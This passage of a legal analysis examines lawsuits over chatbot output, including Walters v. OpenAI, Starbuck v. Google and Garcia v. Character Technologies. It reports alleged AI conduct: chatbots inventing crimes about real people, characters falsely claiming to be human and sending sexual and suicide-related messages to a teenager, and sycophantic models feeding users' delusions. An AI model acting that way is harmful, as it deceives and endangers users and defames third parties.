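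Goldman sees a problem with judging a developer's care by industry practice. OpenAI is large enough to more or less set the standard, so it will probably always meet it, while smaller developers may not. He also expects expensive disputes over what counts as the industry and whether a developer should have adopted some newer safeguard.

### Actual malice when nobody wrote the words

Public figures must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases. Starbuck and Google agreed, for the purposes of the motion, that Starbuck is a public figure. Walters disputed that he was one. He accepted that he was well known in gun-rights circles, but argued that the relevant controversy was the supposed embezzlement at SAF, which ChatGPT had invented. Georgia courts have said that a defendant can't turn someone into a public figure by creating the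 controversy.

This argument is a serious one for anyone whom a chatbot accuses of something nobody had discussed before. Judge Cason nevertheless held that Walters was at least a limited-purpose public figure (a public figure on particular topics) because he was a prominent commentator on gun rights. By his own account, his radio program drew 1.2 million listeners for each 15-minute segment.

To show malice, Walters argued that a company that constantly tells users its product may be wrong knows that it is circulating falsehoods. He also quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anyone else on earth. But knowing that some answers will be false doesn't mean knowing that a particular answer is probably false, and Judge Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this about the answer Riehl received. She treated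 the warnings, together with White's unrebutted testimony about efforts to reduce errors, as evidence of care.

OpenAI also argued more broadly that a plaintiff suing an organization must show that particular people in it acted with actual malice, and that no person at OpenAI had drafted or reviewed the output. Walters replied that this would let a company escape liability for any libel, however severe, by having a machine write it. In a footnote, OpenAI called it "highly unlikely" that he could ever prove actual malice over computer output, but said the court did not need to decide that. Nobody had told OpenAI about the false statement before Walters sued.

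Starbuck, by contrast, says he complained to Google for almost two years. According to the Delaware Superior Court, he posted on X in December 2023 that Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, had falsely tied him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day. He posted again in February 2024, and two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. His lawsuit covers none of the chatbot's statements from that period. All 22 outputs in the suit came after Google's legal department received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025.

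Neither side gave the court the letters, so Judge Adams did not know what they said. She found it enough at this stage that the letters might have identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible for policing the AI's output, and that those people might have done nothing when they could have acted. Google argued that Starbuck should have notified the responsible engineers and explained how they could fix the problem, but it cited no binding case requiring either. The judge also noted that little case law addresses whose state of mind counts when an AI system produces the statement.

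There is a good argument that ignoring notice of a false statement can be evidence of actual malice, even though no human wrote the words. *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 Supreme Court case that created the actual malice rule, concerned statements in a paid advertisement. The Court looked at the state of mind of the people at the newspaper who were responsible for publishing it. By that reasoning, a manager who learns that a chatbot keeps inventing rape accusations against a named man, and could stop it but doesn't, is in much the same position as an editor who reprints an advertisement after learning that it is false.

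A chatbot's falsehoods vary, though, unlike a repeated advertisement. Google could not have known from a letter about a white supremacist that its AI would later describe a shooting. A letter showing that the AI has attached several invented crimes to one name is better evidence, because its readers have reason to doubt the next accusation. Such a warning is much more specific than Altman's general distrust of ChatGPT. Timing will also matter. The first output came two days after the second letter, which is very little time to change a model, but the last came more than nine weeks after it. If Google's engineers tried to fix the problem during those weeks and failed, that would look more like care than recklessness.

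Starbuck also bases his claim of malice on an alleged admission by Google's AI that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google says manipulative prompts probably produced this answer. Judge Adams called the theory "sensational", a word Calvert (2026) repeats in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, but she would not reject it before discovery. She reasoned that if a model can examine its own design and report on it accurately, the admission would show that Google acted deliberately. That is a large assumption, because the system is accused of making things up. The letters are the more promising evidence, because people at Google could have read and understood them.

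The judge distinguished *Walters* on similar grounds. Walters had argued only that OpenAI marketed an error-prone research tool, while Starbuck alleged deliberate design and prior notice. Google also cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of intentional falsehood. Starbuck will still have to prove malice by clear and convincing evidence, but the judge rejected Google's argument that his complaint must meet that standard.

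### Damages

Walters testified that the output had not harmed him and that he was not seeking actual damages. He relied on presumed damages, which Georgia law sometimes allows without proof of loss when a statement falsely accuses someone of a crime. Judge Cason held that his testimony had rebutted the presumption. She also ruled that presumed damages would require actual malice, because the statement concerned a matter of public interest.

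Walters couldn't recover punitive damages either, because Georgia requires a plaintiff to request a retraction first and he never did. He argued that a request would have been pointless, since Riehl already knew the truth and it was unclear how a company could retract a statement made in a private chat. The question of how to retract such a statement is fair, but a request would also have given OpenAI specific notice of the error, and the lack of such notice hurt his case on malice.

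Google argued that Tennessee law governed Starbuck's claim and that Tennessee doesn't presume damages. Judge Adams found that the suit survived even under Tennessee law, because emotional distress is enough to show damages there. Starbuck alleged that he feared an attack on himself or his family, and that the assassination of the political commentator Charlie Kirk and death threats he had received made the fear worse. Judge Adams left the question of whether the outputs caused that distress for later in the case.

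### Starbuck v. Meta and Wolf River v. Google

Starbuck had already sued Meta in the same Delaware court in April 2025, alleging that a chatbot had falsely identified him as a participant in the January 6 riot, and the parties settled four months later, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* (2026).

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company with 200 employees, may have a stronger claim than Walters or Starbuck. It sued Google in March 2025 over an AI Overview, the AI-generated summary above Google's search results. The overview stated that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but not Wolf River. The company alleges that Google's AI mixed up those cases with its business, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*.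 Google's search box also suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who typed the company's name.

Wolf River says customers stopped doing business with it after seeing the statement, which is the kind of loss that Walters disclaimed. Unlike Riehl, those customers presumably had no copy of the real complaint and no friend at the center of the story. Wolf River, a solar installer, is also a less obvious public figure than Walters, a national radio host. If the court treats the company as a private plaintiff, it may not have to prove actual malice to win compensation.

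Wolf River Electric sued in state court in Ramsey County (*Summons*, 2025). Google then moved the suit to federal court, where a judge scheduled a pretrial conference for July 23, 2025, according to Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025). The suit's current status is unclear, and neither source describes a ruling on whether the overview was defamatory.

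## Product liability and the First Amendment in suits over injured users: Garcia v. Character Technologies

Unlike Mark Walters and Robby Starbuck, who sued over what chatbots told other people about them, Megan Garcia sued over what a chatbot told her son. Sewell Setzer III of Florida was 14 when he began using the Character.AI app in April 2023, and he died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

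Character.AI's users chat with "Characters", which imitate fictional people, celebrities or professionals such as therapists. The app was rated for ages 12 and up until August 2024. Sewell talked mostly with Characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. Garcia alleged that he became addicted to the app within a couple of months, grew withdrawn, and saw a therapist who did not know he was using it.

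The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the motions to dismiss on May 21, 2025. Judge Conway let all but one of Garcia's claims go ahead.

### Is the output speech?

Character Technologies had moved to dismiss in January 2025. Its first argument, as outlined in slides from George Mason University (2026), was that the First Amendment prohibits tort liability against media and technology companies for allegedly harmful speech. The defendants relied on their users' rights as listeners, whereas a company making that argument would usually claim its own right to speak.

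People normally can't assert someone else's constitutional rights in court, but Judge Conway let Character Technologies assert its users' First Amendment rights. She compared the company to a beer vendor who had challenged an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The Supreme Court let the vendor argue for the customers' rights because the law restricted the vendor's sales. Garcia's suit would similarly restrict what Character Technologies could offer its users.

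That only got the defendants to the next question, because users have a right to receive speech only if the output is speech. The defendants compared Characters to the computer-controlled figures in video games and to people on social media. Judge Conway wanted them to explain how these things were alike. The Supreme Court protected video games in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it recognized that a company expresses something when it compiles other people's posts into a feed. The defendants, she wrote, had not articulated "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (LLM stands for large language model.)

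Judge Conway took guidance from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*. Barrett reasoned that a company makes an expressive choice when it writes an algorithm to remove posts that support a certain position. If the company instead asks a language model to remove whatever is "hateful" and leaves the model to determine what counts, it is less clear that any human made the choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like the second case, so she was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage".

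Judge Conway declined to rule for the defendants, a decision that Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* calls a "punt". The advocacy group Tech Justice Law, whose founder was one of Garcia's lawyers, overstates the ruling by summarizing it as a holding that the outputs are not protected speech. The defendants could have tried again at summary judgment, with evidence of how the company trained and steered its Characters. Judge Conway also didn't decide whether the company has its own rights as a speaker, or how much protection the output would get if it is speech. The level of protection matters because people can sometimes recover damages for speech, as in defamation cases.

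Eric Goldman thinks the judge was plainly wrong to doubt that strung-together words are speech, since that is what the word means. A court could reasonably ask who the speaker is. On his blog, Goldman partly blames the listeners' rights argument, which avoided that question. He is also uneasy about celebrating a listener's right to receive content when the listener was allegedly addicted to it and came to harm.

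The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, submitted a proposed brief that identifies both developers and users as speakers (FIRE, 2025). It says developers select the training text and adjust the model through feedback until it produces the kind of output they want, and users steer each conversation with their prompts. FIRE pointed out that Garcia's own complaint blamed the defendants' "words" and "deliberate programming decisions". It also noted that Justice Barrett wrote only for herself and suggested only that the First Amendment "might" apply differently to AI. FIRE warned that if AI output were not speech, the government could forbid chatbots to criticize officials. That danger would follow from a ruling that AI output is never speech, but Judge Conway did not make that ruling.

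FIRE's best legal argument comes from the defamation suits. Defamation requires a false statement of fact, so output that isn't speech could not defame anyone. The judges in *Walters* and *Starbuck* applied the actual malice rule to chatbot output. The Supreme Court derived that rule from the First Amendment, so the judges seem to have treated the output as speech, though neither had to decide whether it was.

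Tech Justice Law defends the ruling by arguing that expression requires human intention, which the outputs lack. Developers have given this argument some support. In *Walters*, OpenAI stressed that no person had drafted or reviewed the accusation, and a developer that says in a libel suit that nobody meant the words will sound inconsistent if it calls them its own expression in an injury suit. But a reader can learn from a text or enjoy it even if nobody meant anything by it, so a listener's right doesn't obviously depend on a human speaker's intention. Goldman and FIRE are probably right that most chatbot output is speech. Judge Conway's caution is easier to defend on procedural grounds, because she had no binding precedent on AI output and had to decide before seeing any evidence.

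A harder question is how far the protection reaches when a user is hurt. FIRE cites *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), in which another federal court in Florida refused to hold television networks liable after a minor allegedly became addicted to violent programs and imitated them. Courts have protected record companies and game makers in similar suits. Those companies sent the same work to everyone and knew nothing about the person receiving it, whereas a chatbot generates each reply for one user, often after the user has described their state of mind. That seems a good reason to expect more care from its developer, even if the replies are speech.

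### Defects in the app, and words within it

The defendants' other main argument was that Character.AI is a service, so product liability doesn't apply. Florida follows a standard statement of the law that lists examples of products, including a car, a water heater and a chair, without defining the term. But courts have generally refused to treat words as products, which has defeated strict liability claims such as those over *Dungeons & Dragons* books and violent video games.

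Judge Conway relied on *Brookes v. Lyft*, a 2022 Florida trial court decision. A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. The court treated the app as a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from ideas it conveyed. Judge Conway applied the same distinction, treating Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, but not where they arise from ideas or expressions within it.

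She did not go on to sort the allegations one by one. A rough test is whether the company could fix a fault without changing anything the Characters say:

| Alleged fault | Possible fix | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| No check on users' ages | Verify age at sign-up | App |
| No way to report a problem | Add a reporting tool | App |
| No way for users to exclude indecent content | Add a filter | Mostly app, though the filter works on words |
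| Human mannerisms | Remove the "typing" dots; retrain the model not to stammer | Both |
| Characters that insist they are human | Show a permanent notice, or retrain the model | Mostly expression |
| Sexual messages and remarks about suicide | Change the words | Expression |

The distinction works well for age checks and reporting tools. A missing reporting button expresses very little, and the company could add one without changing any conversations.

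The distinction between the app's design and what its Characters say works badly for the Characters' human mannerisms. The dots that imitate typing are part of the interface, but "Uhm" is a word, and Judge Conway listed the mannerisms among the design complaints. Garcia also objected that Characters falsely claimed to be real people, which is a complaint about what they said. That complaint fits better under Florida's law against deceptive trade practices, which Garcia also invoked and which doesn't require a product. Judge Conway let that claim proceed too.

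Sexual messages and remarks about suicide should fall outside product liability altogether. Yet Judge Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". That reasoning is too broad, because everything a chatbot says is possible only because of its design. The content of the message that distracted the driver in *Brookes* did not matter, but the alleged harm in *Garcia* came through the chatbot's words. Even on a claim about age checks, a jury would have to hear those words to understand why keeping a 14-year-old out might have mattered.

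Judges drew much the same line between design and content in suits against social media companies, where it makes more sense. The company builds the app and other people write the posts, so the line roughly separates the company's conduct from everybody else's. A chatbot's developer is responsible for both the design and the content. If it trains a model to hold users' attention, the training is a design choice, but its effects appear in what the model says.

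Goldman calls the distinction "completely nonsensical". He argues that an app's design is part of its developer's expression, and that nobody can describe the defects without describing what the app conveys. FIRE makes a similar point, citing *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* (2025), a suit over allegedly addictive games. The judge compared such design claims to a rule that authors may not end chapters on cliffhangers. This is a strong objection to claims about how Characters talk, but a weak one to claims about the reporting tool.

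A month after the order, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify their visitors' ages. Goldman had also argued that an app without age checks cannot be defective, because the First Amendment categorically bars the government from requiring them online. That absolute bar no longer exists, though the decision doesn't settle the matter for chatbots.

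### Google as component maker and accomplice

Google neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Shazeer and De Freitas had developed an earlier chatbot, LaMDA, while working at Google. In 2021, Google declined to release LaMDA to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that November the two men left to found Character Technologies. In August 2024, the startup announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a license to its model, and Google rehired both men.

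Under Florida law, the maker of a part is liable if the part itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in building the part into the finished product and the combination caused the defect. Judge Conway found it sufficient that Garcia alleged Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and had supplied the specialized computing without which the app "wouldn't be a product". The judge said Garcia's allegation that Character Technologies had used technology similar to what Google had made public would not have been enough on its own.

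Supplying computing power seems like a limited form of participation. Goldman fears that under this ruling any company that lets others build on its model could be strictly liable for what they make. His worry is reasonable, although the order rests on a closer relationship than that. Many chatbot apps run on a model licensed from a larger developer, and that developer supplies a component much more clearly than Google allegedly did.

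The aiding and abetting claim required actual knowledge, as in *Bouck*, and substantial help. To show knowledge, Garcia cited Google employees' research on LaMDA, including a warning that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text. Judge Conway thought this could show that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. The research is indirect evidence of that, because the employees were writing about Google's own model before Character.AI existed. Goldman notes that the judge could not yet consider what either company had done about the risk since then.

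Google cited *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) to dispute the claim that it had helped Character Technologies cause harm. In that case, the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for terrorists' use of services that were open to everyone. Judge Conway answered that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs.

The founders argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Judge Conway left the question open, allowing Garcia to gather evidence on it and the founders to raise the argument again in 90 days.

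### Duty, causation and emotional distress

To win on negligence, Garcia had to show that the defendants owed Sewell a duty of care. In Florida, a person usually has a duty to prevent another's suicide only after taking custody of them, as a hospital does. Garcia argued that the company's control over the app was comparable to custody, but she cited no authority and Judge Conway did not accept the argument.

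The judge separately found a duty of care under *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.*, a 1992 Florida Supreme Court decision. It requires anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk of harm to take precautions if they can control the risk. Because Garcia had repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew of the dangers, releasing the app to the public was enough to create the duty. The *McCain* rule is broad and doesn't depend on whether the app is a product, so a negligence claim could survive even if a higher court rejected the distinction between app and expression.

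Causation would have been the harder issue at trial. On the failure to warn, Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app had she known the risks. The defendants replied that she should have alleged that she habitually read warnings, but the judge knew of no such requirement. Whether the app caused his death was a separate question, and the judge had only the complaint's account of it. His therapist had diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and had blamed social media, and the defendants could have used both facts to argue for other causes.

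Judge Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts require outrageous conduct, which typically means offensive physical contact, and Sewell's conversations all took place through a phone or other device. The judge added that any such conduct was directed at Sewell, not at his mother, who was not present. If the claim does require physical contact, hardly any chatbot user in Florida could bring it.

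### The refused appeal and the settlement

The defendants asked Judge Conway for permission to appeal the speech question immediately to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. To grant it, she had to find a debatable and controlling question of law whose answer could shorten the case. FIRE supported the request, as did the digital-rights groups CDT and EFF in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). The technology trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025) backed Google's own motion. The judge rejected four requests to file outside briefs because she found them unhelpful, according to Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025).

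In a filing quoted in Mealey's *Family* (2025), Garcia conceded that the speech questions might be "controversial, important, or potentially influential for courts", but argued that answering them would do little to advance her case. Judge Conway refused permission for an immediate appeal on July 15, 2025. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would continue even if the defendants won the appeal, and that the appeals court would have to examine the factual allegations. The first reason contradicts FIRE's argument that a ruling on speech might end the suit entirely.

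A court filing of January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had settled with Character Technologies, both founders and Google. Duffy reported for CNN that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not available. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) described the agreement as "in principle". The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the suit for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement came before any trial or Eleventh Circuit ruling, so the case gives other judges only one trial judge's reading of a complaint to draw on.

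### Rulings in later suits

Families have since filed many suits against OpenAI, and several early rulings in them concern procedure. California's courts have assigned twelve of the suits, including one by the family of Adam Raine, who was 16, to a single judge in San Francisco as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The title reflects the plaintiffs' theory, but the order coordinating the cases doesn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces part of the plaintiffs' motion, which described eight of the cases, including five over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

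In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg says that ChatGPT fed his paranoid delusions for months before he killed his mother and himself. His mother's estate is suing separately in state court. On April 13, 2026 (Daily Journal, 2026), Judge Richard Seeborg, who also decided *Bouck*, denied OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause the federal case. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports his reasoning on duty, which was that encouraging a user to harm himself is not necessarily the same as encouraging him to harm others, and that a failure to warn depends on which of those risks OpenAI knew about. He did not rule on whether ChatGPT is a product or its output is speech.

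On the same day, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked until a hearing on May 6, cutting him off from ChatGPT's output. His former girlfriend says he used ChatGPT to harass her while it fueled his delusions. OpenAI had suspended the account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

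### Arguments in the newer filings

The coordinated plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequately testing its "sycophantic design", meaning its tendency to agree with and flatter users. The National Law Review groups their suits with *Garcia* as part of a growing number of product claims over language models. Sycophancy is hard to classify as either a feature of the app or expression. It looks like a design feature because it comes from how a developer trains a model and appears across millions of conversations, but users encounter it only as words. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a University of Minnesota law journal article, says courts are unlikely to extend strict liability this far because they have typically viewed software as a service. It says the negligence claims will probably depend on causation.

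Google has used the distinction between design and output in its own defense. In March 2026, Joel Gavalas sued the company over the suicide of his son Jonathan, who was 36. He alleges that its chatbot Gemini drew Jonathan into escalating delusions and sent him on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport, as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press. Google moved to dismiss in May, arguing that the complaint describes design but is really about output (MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026)) and that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable for product liability (Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026)).

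A defect is harder to prove when output varies, since no two users receive the same conversation. A plaintiff could instead try to prove a tendency, by testing how often the model encourages a delusional user and whether a different design would do so less often. Google's public response to the suit, *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, also describes a tendency when it says that its models "generally perform well" in such conversations.

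In a Florida federal suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI has focused its defense on duty, arguing that it had no means of knowing about his plan and was not legally obliged to give anyone a warning that might have stopped him (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow also argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

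*Garcia* supports the plaintiff's argument that OpenAI owed a duty of care, though it doesn't bind the judge in her case. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway asked only whether the defendants had created a general risk that they could control. OpenAI might have foreseen that some users would seek help with violence, even if it didn't know about the gunman. Its ignorance of his plan still matters to causation and to what it could reasonably have done. Much will depend on what he typed and whether OpenAI's systems flagged it.
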